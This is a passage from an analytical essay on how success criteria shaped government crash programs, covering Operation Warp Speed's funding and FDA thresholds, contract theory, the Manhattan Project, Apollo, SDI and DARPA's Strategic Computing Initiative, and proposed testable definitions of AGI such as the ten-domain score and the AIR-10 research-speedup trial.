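The stronger company needs a prize of $2 billion and the weaker one needs $10 billion. A government that offers everyone the same prize and wants both companies to take part must offer $10 billion. Its expected cost is (0.5 + 0.1) × $10 billion, or $6 billion. Under push funding, it would pay each company's costs, for a total of $2 billion.

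The extra $4 billion goes to the stronger company, which would have taken part for a $2 billion prize. If the government knew each company's chances and could offer each a different prize, the expected cost of pull funding would also be $2 billion. Warp Speed negotiated separate prices, so the example probably overstates what a program run entirely on pull funding would have cost.

D'Souza and colleagues cite earlier work that recommended covering about 85% of companies' costs with push funding and leaving the other 15% to pull funding. Each company then risks $150 million of its own money, and a $1.5 billion prize is enough to attract the weaker company. The government pays $1.7 billion up front and expects to pay $0.9 billion in prizes, for an expected total of $2.6 billion. The table applies the same arithmetic to five companies with chances of success of 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

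| Funding | Expected cost, two companies | Expected cost, five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Pull only | $6 billion | $15 billion |
| Push only | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| 85% push, 15% pull | $2.6 billion | $6.5 billion |

Push funding looks cheapest here because the example leaves out its weaknesses. A company might exaggerate its costs, charge other work to the program, or take the money for a pet project with little chance of success. The mixed scheme costs more than push funding alone, but it gives companies a reason to finish, and to drop out if they don't believe in their product.

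With this mix, less of the spending depends on the success criterion. In the five-company case, prizes make up about a third of the expected cost, and the government could pay the rest without defining success precisely. However, the companies' incentive to deliver something useful comes largely from the prizes. D'Souza and colleagues point out that a payment per dose rewards a company for making a practical vaccine in quantity, and does so better than push funding or milestone payments.

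### The delivery target

Warp Speed's goal was to deliver 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines easily met the requirements for safety and effectiveness in December 2020. The program missed its delivery target, though by how much depends on how the target is interpreted.

The health department's version of the goal set a deadline of January 2021 for the first doses, which arrived early, but none for the full 300 million doses. D'Souza and colleagues also describe the goal as delivering all 300 million by January. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of that month, about 21% of that figure. When the White House introduced Slaoui in May 2020, he predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of the year. BioCentury, a trade publication, later judged his prediction too optimistic by an order of magnitude.

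The product test had a published threshold and an agency to apply it, but companies still struggled with limited manufacturing capacity. One manufacturer told GAO that materials it used to receive within a week were taking 4 to 12 weeks. Skilled workers were scarce too, and officials asked for 16 Defense Department staff to work temporarily in quality control at two plants.

Contracts could have rewarded faster delivery, but D'Souza and colleagues explain why this is difficult. A company may miss a deadline for reasons outside its control, and a penalty large enough to match the harm from a delayed vaccine would scare most companies away. Moderna's $3 bonus was for early authorization, not early delivery, and the company beat the deadline by six weeks. Supply improved within a few months, and by late March 2021 the government had distributed about 180.6 million doses.

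### Treatments and tests for the virus

Warp Speed's original goal, quoted in American Affairs' *Inside Operation Warp Speed*, covered "therapeutics, and diagnostics" (treatments and tests for infection) as well as vaccines. According to slides by D'Souza and colleagues, the program eventually focused on vaccines and spun off the other two. Its reputation as a success therefore rests partly on a narrower goal than its original one.

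The treatment and testing programs used many of the same methods. Each had one scientific leader and one operational leader, supported several products at once and paid for manufacturing early. The United States had started testing more slowly than South Korea, but the testing program helped 32 products get emergency authorization and helped bring over 840 million tests to the commercial market. For treatments, the National Institutes of Health ran trials under nine shared protocols, which let researchers compare several drugs with a single control group.

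By November 2020 the FDA had authorized four treatments for emergency use, but authorization under a looser standard did not necessarily mean that a treatment worked. The four included convalescent plasma, for which the evidence was weak, and hydroxychloroquine, whose authorization the FDA had revoked in June. The antibody treatments that officials favored were relatively easy to make and could both prevent and treat infection, but they became less effective as the virus changed.

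This comparison is at best suggestive support for the argument about criteria, because too many things differed at once. A vaccine trial could count infections that caused symptoms, whereas a treatment might aim to prevent infection, keep patients out of hospital or save people already in intensive care. A single threshold would have been harder to write for treatments, and authorization required only that a treatment "may be effective". But D'Souza and colleagues attribute the difference to smaller budgets, a less well-defined set of investments and looser coordination. They do not mention unclear regulation, and they think the record needs more research before anyone can judge it precisely. The shared protocols also gave treatments a fairly clear common test, and the results were still mixed.

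### How much the criteria explain

D'Souza and colleagues identify features of Warp Speed that should have helped in theory, but they don't estimate how much each one contributed. GAO doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria either. Doing so would be difficult because all six candidates faced the same FDA standard, so that standard can't explain why Pfizer had an authorized vaccine in December 2020 while Sanofi hadn't started its phase 3 trial by March 2021.

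A clear goal is not enough to make a crash program succeed. D'Souza and colleagues list the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American effort from 1984 to 1993 to build missile defenses in space, among programs with a clearly defined objective. It cost about $63 billion in 2023 dollars and never put a working system into orbit. Ordinary vaccines also have to satisfy the FDA, yet they usually take ten years or more.

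Money explains some of the speed. Building factories before the trials ended was expensive, but D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that having the program's manufacturing capacity three months sooner would have reduced the harm to the United States by $390 billion. Development money was not decisive for every company, however. Pfizer took none and Moderna took a lot, yet the FDA authorized their vaccines a week apart. Pfizer was large enough to pay for its own trials, while Moderna might not have been able to raise enough capital quickly.

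Both vaccines used mRNA, which is a strong reason to credit earlier research. The Pentagon's research agency had awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to work on the technology. D'Souza and colleagues also point to the Second World War, when a US commission developed a licensed flu vaccine in less than two years, building on research that began in the 1930s. Crash programs in the 1940s for anthrax and other less well-understood diseases failed, and no trial standard could have made up for the missing science.

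Backing several candidates improved the odds of getting a working vaccine. D'Souza and colleagues modeled 20 candidates, of which the four strongest each had a 28.8% chance of success. If those four were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴, or 74.3%. But three of them used the same technology and might all fail together, which lowers the figure to 63.1%. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine raises the figure to 65.8%, even though the mRNA vaccine's own chance was only 21.6%. Even with all 20 candidates, the model gives about a 13% chance that none would work, so Warp Speed, which had six, was probably also lucky.

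High infection rates also helped, mainly because the FDA's criteria covered severe cases as well as overall efficacy. Pfizer had planned for 1.3% of its placebo group to fall ill in a year. About 0.9% did so in roughly two months of follow-up, around four times the planned rate. At the planned rate, the trial would have had about 38 placebo cases and 2 vaccine cases in the same time. By the approximation given earlier, the lower bound on efficacy would have been about 78%, so the vaccine would still have passed the main test. But the placebo group would have had about two severe cases instead of nine. The FDA generally wanted at least five, so Pfizer would probably have had to wait for more.

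*Rules for Operating at Warp Speed*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a different explanation, that such rapid progress required the government to depart from its usual ways of working. The criteria could also have played a role, because officials could relax their own procedures more safely when a separate agency, the FDA, still had to approve the result. This is an inference that the article does not make.

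The criteria's influence on spending is clearest in the Pfizer agreement. The government could promise almost $2 billion for a product that did not yet exist, without seeing inside the factory or paying for the trials, because both sides could rely on the FDA to decide whether the vaccine worked. The other five agreements paid for steps along the way, so they could have been made under a much vaguer standard. But the government would then have owned hundreds of millions of doses with no agreed way to decide whether to use them.

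## What happens when the result cannot be specified in advance

Governments often buy things they can't fully describe, such as scientific research or the running of a prison. Economists have found that the buyer can still sign a contract in these cases, but it usually has to pay the supplier's costs whatever the outcome, keep more control over the work, or use its own staff. This research only partly supports the idea that a government needs a success criterion before it can start a crash program. Earlier programs help to show which kind of criterion matters.

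### Contracts with gaps

A contract is incomplete if it doesn't settle what should happen in some situations that later arise. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, use this idea to explain when a government should hire a private company and when it should rely on its own employees. They argue that if a contract could cover everything, the government could get the same result from either. In practice unexpected things happen, and whoever controls the facility decides how to respond, a power economists call residual control. The company has this power in a private prison, and the government has it in a public one.

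In their model, a manager can spend effort on cutting costs (e) and on improving quality (i). Both sides can see this effort, but neither could prove it in court, so they can't make it part of the contract. The results are:

Benefit to society = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

Cost of the service = C₀ − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ are the benefit and cost of the basic service that the contract describes. Cost cutting saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), for example because a prison hires less qualified guards. Improvements add β(i), net of any extra running costs.

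Society gains from more cost cutting as long as an extra dollar of effort saves more than a dollar after subtracting the damage to quality. A private contractor keeps the savings and doesn't pay for the damage, so it cuts too much. Suppose that spending e million dollars on cost cutting saves 4√e million dollars and does d × e million dollars of damage. The contractor spends $4 million whatever d is, because at that point one more dollar of effort saves exactly one dollar. If d is 0.1, the best amount for society is about $3.3 million, and the contractor's choice lowers the net gain only slightly, from $3.64 million to $3.60 million. If d is 0.9, the best amount is about $1.1 million, and the contractor's choice lowers the net gain from $2.1 million to $0.4 million.

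Government employees, by contrast, have weak incentives both to save money and to improve the service, because they need permission to change anything and the government can replace them once it has learned their ideas. Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision is always cheaper in their model but that its quality may be better or worse. A government should do the work itself when cost cutting would badly damage something the contract leaves out, unless contractors are also much better at improving quality. The model assumes that cost cutting never does more damage than it saves, so its results understate the case for public control where a contractor's shortcuts could cause a disaster.

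"The Proper Scope of Government" favors private contractors for weapons. A company might cut corners on a weapon, but the government can require it to meet "well-specified performance requirements", and companies probably have better incentives to invent. The paper favors keeping foreign policy in government because nobody can list in advance what diplomats will need to do. If the State Department were a private contractor and Russia renounced communism, the government would have to pay the contractor to change its policy. The government could try to recover that money up front by auctioning the contract for a huge sum, but bidders might not be able to afford it.

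Hart and colleagues also consider what could happen if a private company owned the country's nuclear weapons. In an emergency, the company could threaten to withhold them unless the government paid more. A general could try something similar, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion. It would have to wait for the company to clearly break its contract, and by then it might be too late.

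Vaccines were closer to weapons than to foreign policy because the FDA's standard covered most of the qualities a company might otherwise have neglected. Under the theory, private development would therefore have been the better choice in 2020 even without an emergency.

### Fixed prices and cost-plus contracts

A buyer who does hire a company can pay a fixed price or use a cost-plus contract, which repays the company's costs and adds a fee. A fixed price gives the company a reason to save money, but it makes changes expensive because the company can demand a new price whenever the buyer wants something different. Bajari and Tadelis (2001) model this trade-off in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, drawing on facts about private construction. In their model, the buyer can pay for a more complete design to reduce later changes. They find that cost-plus contracts work better for more complex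 projects.

Suppose a fixed-price contract would lead a builder to save $10 million on a $100 million project compared with a cost-plus contract, but each change to the plans would cost $2 million in negotiation and delay. If the buyer expects three changes, the fixed price is better by $4 million. At five changes the two contracts are equal, and at eight the cost-plus contract is better by $6 million. The choice therefore depends on how well the buyer understands the project before work begins.

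Bajari and Tadelis add in their 1999 draft that cost-plus contracts become more attractive when finishing early is more valuable, as it is in any crash program. They conclude that a buyer does better to make sufficiently complex products in-house.

A government can still hire a company without specifying a success criterion, and cost-plus contracts exist largely for that purpose. But the company then has less pressure to economize, and the government has to take part in decisions during the work because the contract doesn't settle them in advance. Pfizer's vaccine agreement could have a fixed price and almost no government involvement because the government didn't expect to change what it wanted.

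### Paying for the part that can be measured

A buyer might try to avoid these costs by paying for one quality it can measure. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when pay depends on only some parts of a job. In its best-known example, a teacher paid according to pupils' test scores may spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity or creative thinking.

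A hypothetical supplier builds a machine that has to be both fast and reliable. The machine's value is its speed multiplied by its reliability, because speed is worthless in a machine that keeps breaking down. The buyer can measure speed precisely but can't measure reliability well, although a simple inspection could enforce a minimum reliability of 2 points. Each unit of work adds one point to either speed or reliability. For a flat fee, the supplier will do 12 units of work and divide them as the buyer asks. If the buyer offers a bonus for each point of speed, the supplier will do 16 units.

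| Payment | Speed | Reliability | Total work | Value of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| Speed bonus, with inspection | 14 | 2 | 16 | 28 |
| Speed bonus, no inspection | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The bonus gets the supplier to work a third harder but makes the machine worse. If the supplier had divided its 16 units equally, the value would have been 64, but the buyer has no way to pay for that outcome.

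This result depends on speed and reliability competing for the same effort, and on the buyer needing both. If the machine's value were speed plus reliability, the bonus would raise it from 12 to 16, before subtracting the cost of the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom can therefore explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has a good, objective measure of output and employees respond strongly to incentives. Rewarding the measured task could lead employees to neglect another task that matters as much.

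The vaccine test mostly avoided this problem. It didn't measure transmission, but a company had no obvious way to make its vaccine better at preventing illness by making it worse at preventing transmission. A company could more plausibly have traded away safety, since a higher dose might protect people better but cause more side effects, but the FDA measured safety directly. Buying vaccines based on a single efficacy percentage would have been much more dangerous without the other requirements.

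### Rules for choosing a problem

Contract theory starts with a buyer who has already decided to act. Other writers have asked which problems suit a large technological effort at all. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who both study science policy, proposed three rules in *Three Rules for Technological Fixes* (2008), an essay in *Nature*:

1. The technology must largely contain the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution.
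2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to make a decisive difference when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists.

"Three rules for technological fixes" (Sarewitz and Nelson, 2008) compares vaccines with methods of teaching children to read. A vaccine produces immunity in much the same way in any clinic, and researchers can count how many people fall ill. The results of a teaching method depend on the teacher, the pupil and the school, and experts disagree about which results to count. Decades of research have improved vaccines far more reliably than the teaching of reading.

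The second rule comes closest to requiring a success criterion, but Sarewitz and Nelson ask for looser criteria than the FDA's thresholds. Their criteria have to be clear enough for people to agree on whether the technology works, but nobody has to write them into a contract. The rules also concern whether a technology will solve a social problem, while a crash program can succeed in building a technology without solving such a problem.

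*How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed* (Robertson and Wu, 2023), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization, gives a shorter test for programs modeled on Warp Speed, with two conditions. Most people with a stake in the problem, including federal leaders, private partners and the relevant public, must agree on an urgent and specific goal. The fundamental research must also already exist, so that the remaining work is to develop it for a particular use on a large scale.

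They suggest assessing the second condition with technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that the Defense Department and NASA use to rate a technology's maturity. Level 1 is basic research and level 9 is a technology in use. Robertson and Wu describe level 5 as a successful laboratory demonstration within a partly or fully integrated system and treat it as a sensible minimum. D'Souza and colleagues put mRNA vaccines at about level 6 or 7 just before the pandemic. They add an upper limit, because a technology near level 9 needs help with adoption more than invention.

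Robertson and Wu use curing cancer as an example of a goal that is too broad. Nearly everyone wants a cure and the need is urgent, so the goal meets most of the first condition. But cancer is many diseases, each with its own research problems, and no single product or trial could show that someone had cured it. A program to cure one type of leukemia would be specific enough to test, though the research might still not be ready.

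These conditions are sensible, but the evidence behind them is thin. Robertson and Wu developed them from notes on a 2022 conference about Warp Speed that several of the program's leaders attended. Participants in one successful program can describe what helped them, but they can't show that programs without those features fail. Robertson and Wu also apply the first condition loosely, since their proposed uses include faster construction of public transport and railways, a goal that seems hardly more specific than curing cancer.

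### Two programs that reached their goals

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are the usual models for a crash program, and each had a result that outsiders could recognize. The table compares them with two programs that did not achieve their goals.

| Program | What counted as success | Who could check | Who chose the design | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | A working atomic bomb | Anyone who saw or measured the explosion | The army and its scientists | Tested a bomb in July 1945 and produced two types |
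| Apollo, 1961–1972 | A person on the Moon and safely back by the end of the 1960s | The public and foreign observers | NASA | First landing in July 1969, last in December 1972 |
| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1984–1993 | A missile defense that worked, survived attack and cost less than defeating it | Nobody could check fully without a war | A Defense Department office | No system in orbit; the government changed its aims and renamed the office |
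| Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–1993 | Machine intelligence, with several military demonstrations | Mainly the agency that paid for it | The agency and its contractors | Ended without general machine intelligence |

The Manhattan Project began with a clear problem but no settled design. Martin and Halina stress in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that physicists had already done most of the basic science. The physicists knew that enough of the right kind of atom in a small enough space would explode. The remaining problems were making the material and bringing it together properly. After the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945, everyone at the project knew it had succeeded.

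The design changed before that test. Engineers had hoped to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as they planned to do with uranium. They found that plutonium made in reactors would start to react too soon, and had to compress it with explosives instead. A contract that specified an explosion rather than the original, unworkable method would have needed no change.

Apollo went through a similar process. President Kennedy announced the goal in May 1961, more than a year before NASA decided how to reach the Moon. Its engineers compared using a single giant rocket with joining spacecraft in orbit around the Earth or the Moon. They chose lunar orbit, which required a separate landing craft that hardly anyone had planned on at first. The goal stayed the same throughout, and foreign observatories could follow the flights by radio.

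D'Souza and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project at $37 billion and Apollo at $177 billion in 2023 dollars. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, estimate that each took about 0.4% of US economic output in its peak year. They argue that money on this scale helps only after researchers have divided a problem into parts that many people can work on at once. For the bomb, those parts included enriching uranium and shaping the explosives.

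A clear test of success cannot make up for missing science. Levin and Maas argue that if the United States had spent 40% of its economic output on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known how to divide up the work. Yet someone in 1932 could have described the goal. H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, and a large enough explosion would have been as easy to recognize in 1935 as it was in 1945.

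The success criteria for the Manhattan Project and Apollo also covered very little. Martin and Halina point out that the Manhattan Project was plainly a success only if success means producing the device. A group of its own physicists urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon and predicted an arms race, and the project had no effective way to respond. Apollo's narrow criterion was less of a problem, but it didn't include any lasting use for the hardware, and the landings stopped three and a half years after the first.

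In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, former government officials Matt Chessen and Craig Martell (2025) prefer Apollo to the Manhattan Project as a model for AI because Apollo was public and civilian-led, whereas the Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single use. Their own program would pursue trustworthy AI, wide adoption, new energy supplies, better data and careful diplomacy with China. Some of these goals could have measurable targets, but the program as a whole has no equivalent of the moon landing, which made it easy for the public to judge whether Apollo had succeeded.

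### Two programs that did not

The Strategic Defense Initiative is harder to classify. President Reagan proposed it in 1983 as a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which was more a hope than a test. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, his adviser on arms control, set out much more precise conditions. A missile defense had to be effective, survive an attack on itself, and be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding to the defense had to cost less than adding enough missiles to overcome it. Otherwise the Soviet Union could defeat the system by building more weapons.

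These were logically clear success criteria, but they were hard to apply. Suppose a warhead costs $2 million and ten decoys cost another $1 million, while an interceptor costs $1 million. If the defense can tell the warhead from the decoys, it needs one interceptor and passes the cost test, at $1 million against $3 million. If it can't, it needs eleven interceptors, spends $11 million and fails. The result depends on how good the decoys are, and the Soviet Union would have designed those after seeing the defense.

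No trial could show whether the Strategic Defense Initiative would stop a Soviet missile attack, in the way that a vaccine trial shows efficacy. Engineers could test a single interceptor against a single target, but they couldn't stage an attack by thousands of missiles. In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society, the main association of US physicists, concluded that it would take a decade or more of research to decide whether laser and particle-beam weapons could be effective and survive an attack. The program's managers moved from one design to another, including lasers and swarms of small interceptors. In 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the Clinton administration renamed the office and shifted its focus to defense against shorter-range missiles.

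Nitze's criteria may have been useful even though nobody could fully check them. They gave critics in Congress and elsewhere a standard that the proposed systems had not met, and the government never deployed any of them. Helping to stop a bad purchase is part of the purpose of a criterion, although the end of the Cold War and the immature technology could explain the outcome on their own.

The Strategic Computing Initiative was the closest of the four to a crash program for AI. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran it from 1983 to 1993 and wanted computers that could see, understand speech and reason. It planned to demonstrate them in an unmanned land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Levin and Maas put the spending at about $100 million a year, or roughly $1 billion in total. The Moon landing cost far more, even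 after adjusting for inflation.

The demonstrations gave DARPA results it could observe, such as whether a vehicle stayed on the road. But a vehicle that could follow a road was not strong evidence that its builders were close to general machine intelligence, since they could make progress on one task with methods that didn't help with others. This is a version of the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, because DARPA could measure performance in a demonstration much more easily than it could measure intelligence. In the later 1980s the agency shifted money toward faster computers, where progress was easier to see.

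Levin and Maas describe DARPA's understanding of what it was attempting as very primitive. They blame its mistaken belief that the science was ready for a large engineering effort, rather than the missing definition. Their explanation is at least as plausible as one based on criteria, because DARPA's contractors would almost certainly have failed even a perfect test for machine intelligence if it had written one in 1983.

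### Could anyone have written a product profile?

In an early draft of their study, D'Souza and colleagues found it "hard to imagine" that anyone could have written a technical product profile well in advance for the Manhattan Project or Apollo, and concluded that pull funding would have been impractical for both. The published chapter omits this passage, but the claim is worth testing because, if true, it would explain why the state directed both projects itself.

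The objection that a result cannot be specified in advance holds if specifying it means describing the design. Nobody could have correctly specified the plutonium bomb in 1942 or Apollo's landing craft in May 1961. The objection is much weaker if specifying the result means describing its performance. In 1941, Britain's MAUD Committee estimated that a bomb containing about 25 pounds of uranium would have the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. Officials could have offered to pay for any bomb that reached that force and fitted in an aircraft. Kennedy's goal for Apollo needed only a little more detail to serve as a condition for payment.

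Pull funding would probably have failed whatever the wording. Apollo cost about $25.8 billion in the money of the time. By the formula in the vaccine example, a company that gave itself an even chance of success would have wanted a prize of $51.6 billion. It would have had to raise the $25.8 billion first and trust Congress to pay years later. With the bomb, a further problem was that no government would want a private company to own one, for the reasons Hart and colleagues give. Another difference, mentioned in the draft, is that the government wanted a few special products rather than millions of identical ones.

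The state had several good reasons to direct these projects, and the lack of a specification was only one of them. We therefore can't conclude from the two cases that it took over the design because it couldn't describe what it wanted.

The draft's argument is more convincing for the components than for the final result. The government hired private companies to build most of the equipment, and their instructions had to change as everyone learned more. It mostly paid them by reimbursing their costs, as Bajari and Tadelis would predict. DuPont built the plutonium plants for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and NASA's main Apollo contracts began as cost-plus agreements. Officials had a clear test for the final result but bought the components under contracts that left many details open.

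### An end test and a specification

The argument about frontier AI requires distinguishing an end test from a detailed specification. An end test is an observation that shows whether a program has reached its goal, such as an explosion of a certain size or a crew's return from the Moon. A detailed specification lists the properties the product must have. It may describe the design, as a blueprint does, or only the performance, as the FDA's vaccine guidance did.

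An end test lets a government know when to stop and whether it got what it wanted. The test can be crude, because the officials who direct the work can handle whatever it leaves out. General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, didn't need a contract clause on the bomb's weight or the safety of its fuse, because the people building it took his orders.

A government that wants to leave the design to a company has to write down in advance every important quality that the company might otherwise neglect. A third party also has to be able to verify the result, or the two sides will argue over payment. Hart and colleagues build their model around this gap between what both sides can see and what a court could confirm. The FDA's standard gave the vaccine program an unusually good solution to this problem.

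The amount of detail also depends on how the buyer plans to use the product. Robertson and Wu note that NASA used fixed milestone payments to fund SpaceX and others to develop spacecraft to carry supplies to orbit, which was by then a much more familiar task than landing on the Moon.

### Precondition or advantage

One clear success without an end test would refute the claim that such a test is a precondition for success, though no number of successes with one would prove it. None of the four programs refutes it. The two that succeeded had an end test that outsiders could check. The Strategic Defense Initiative had criteria that nobody could fully apply, and the Strategic Computing Initiative had demonstrations that fell well short of its main ambition.

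However, the same four programs fit other explanations equally well. The two successes had mature science and much larger annual budgets than the Strategic Computing Initiative. The two failures started before researchers knew how to do the central task. Sorting the programs by the state of their science instead of their criteria would produce the same two groups.

D'Souza and colleagues name seven innovation missions in US history, including the Human Genome Project, GPS and the Space Shuttle, and most of them achieved their goals. The researchers found their candidates by asking an AI chatbot for important government projects with a tangible goal and a deadline. That is reasonable for a survey of missions, but it excludes programs with vague goals, whatever their results, so we can't use the list to judge whether such programs do worse.

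The Office of Scientific Research and Development, described in the draft by D'Souza and colleagues, may be an exception. It coordinated American research during the Second World War and helped produce radar-guided glide bombs and the antimalarial drug quinacrine. The office had no single end test, but it worked fast, spent heavily and is widely regarded as a success. Each of its projects did have a military user who could tell whether the product worked, so the office could also be seen as a collection of small programs, each with its own end test. Either way, a government can run an urgent research effort without defining one final result for all of it.

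In their published chapter, D'Souza and colleagues make the weaker claim that a mission is more likely to succeed the more concretely its goal can be specified. The history supports that claim and perhaps a slightly stronger one. For a program that aims at one technical result, an end test that outsiders can check seems close to necessary, though partly for the trivial reason that without one nobody could agree that the program had succeeded.

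The history doesn't support the same claim for a detailed specification, since the Manhattan Project and Apollo both started without one. A specification is a precondition only when a government wants to pay on delivery and leave the design to the company, and that follows from how contracts work more than from these cases. In both successes, the government instead began with a clear end test and an incomplete design, and its own officials decided what to build.

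## No agreed target: what would count as success in frontier AI

People have proposed several definitions of AGI and similar goals, and at least one large commercial agreement has depended on such a definition. A government that wanted to pay a company on delivery, as the US government paid Pfizer, would need a target that a referee could check and that the company could meet only by building roughly what the government wanted. Most of the proposed definitions meet one of these requirements better than the other.

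### The commission's definition

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first recommendation is that Congress fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It describes AGI as systems that are as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains and that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

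The two standards differ, since a system that equaled the best living mathematician without outdoing her would meet only the first. The recommendation doesn't list the tasks, set a pass mark or name a judge.

The words "every task" would also make the payment depend heavily on the number of tasks in the exam. Suppose a system has a 99.9% chance of beating the best human at any one task, and its results on different tasks are independent. Its chance of winning all of them is 0.999 raised to the number of tasks, or 90% for 100 tasks, 37% for 1,000 and about 0.005% for 10,000.

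The commission's specific proposals don't depend on a definition of AGI. It wants Congress to give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding for AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wants items the project needs to get a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that moves defense orders to the front of suppliers' queues. These measures would supply inputs to the project. Their stated purpose is American "AGI leadership", and a country could lead at any level of AI ability.

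A recommendation to Congress doesn't have to include a test for success, since an agency could write one later. Kennedy's goal for Apollo was only a sentence long, but it described an event that anyone would recognize. The agency in charge of an AGI program would have to come up with such an event itself.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers something much closer to a test. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. It divides cognition into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system with all 100 points counts as AGI.

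| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, so the table is more useful for showing how the score works than for judging current systems.

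If a contract paid only at 100 points, a company might go unpaid because its system fell short on one minor skill. A lower pass mark could let through a system with a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90 with zero for long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. Reynolds (2025) makes the same complaint about equal domain weights in *From Checklists to Clusters*. The result also depends on how the scores are combined. Under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten domain scores together and takes the tenth root, GPT-5 would drop from 57 to zero because one of its scores is zero.

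A contract could deal with this by requiring a minimum in every domain as well as a high total. The FDA similarly set conditions on both the estimate of efficacy and its lower bound.

The grading is harder to standardize. Hendrycks and colleagues list tasks and give examples, but they deliberately don't supply a fixed exam, because automatic tests usually cover too little of the ability they are meant to measure. They advise graders to reword questions or use similar new ones, in case companies have trained their models on material close to the test. Graders can use the best tests available at the time, and different people may arrive at different scores. This is sensible for a scientific debate, but if a billion dollars depended on the score, a company that fell two points short would certainly demand another grader. Reported scores already differ slightly. *A Coherence-Based Measure of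 AGI* (2025) gives GPT-5's total as 58, perhaps from an earlier version of the Hendrycks paper.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) audits rival definitions of AGI. It rates the ten-domain definition highly for fixing its domains in advance, so that a company can't pass by excelling at a convenient few. However, it finds that the definition doesn't settle whether prompted performance is enough. A model might solve a problem only after an expert has written careful instructions for it, and a contract would have to specify whether that counts.

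Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure human-level ability, not economic value, and they leave out physical skills and specialized professional know-how. The government could therefore pay for a system that earns all 100 points but cannot do the military or scientific work for which the government wanted AGI.

### Ten years of research in one

Sebastien Laye proposes aiming for an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, which avoids the argument over human-level intelligence. His Washington Examiner column takes this target, called AIR-10, from a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and treats it as a first stage on the way to AGI. The study also describes a test for AIR-10, which the column leaves out.

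*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, uses AIR-10 as the precise target its forecasting workshop needed. It rejects other definitions of advanced AI as too vague, not clearly transformative, or limited to one kind of effect. AIR-10 covers research on algorithms and new model designs, but not the engineering of large training runs or the design of better chips.

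In the test, an organizer would randomly assign research teams to work either for ten weeks without any AI made after 2022 or for one week with the new system. Judges would then rate the research without knowing which teams had produced it. The system would qualify if one week with it produced research as good as ten weeks without it. Of the candidate targets, this one is closest to a vaccine trial because it has a control group, random assignment and blinded assessment.

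A tenfold speedup is also hard to reach by being good at only part of the job. If AI does a share *a* of the original work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

Speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − a + a/s)

An AI that wrote all the code instantly but left researchers with a fifth of their original work could speed them up only fivefold. If it could help with 95% of the work, it would have to do that part 19 times faster to achieve a tenfold speedup overall. The original time includes waiting for experiments to run, so a company couldn't win the prize with a coding assistant alone.

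The study doesn't say how many teams the test would need, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose judges compare teams in pairs, one from each condition, and the contract copies the form of the FDA's rule, so that teams with the AI must win at least half the comparisons and the lower end of the 95% interval must be above 30%. If they win exactly half, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of pairs. It drops below 20 percentage points at about 25 pairs. With five people in each team, the trial would use 1,375 researcher-weeks, or about 26 years of work. At an assumed $1 million per researcher per year, the work would cost about $26 million, a little over 1% of the value of Pfizer's first agreement. Computing power would be an additional cost.

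Finding the people would be harder than finding the money. The definition refers to leading research teams, and most leading AI researchers work for the companies that would be competing for the payment. The trial would take 125 of them away from their usual tools for ten weeks. Blinding would also be weaker than in a vaccine trial, because every team would know whether it had the AI, and judges might recognize the AI's style. And the importance of a research result is not always clear within a few weeks.

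*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* says in a footnote that the test may never be run. In that case, a panel of experts would decide by comparing how fast teams progressed before and after they got the system. This comparison is good enough to settle a forecast but a much weaker basis for a payment, because a team might have sped up for other reasons, such as more computing power or better staff.

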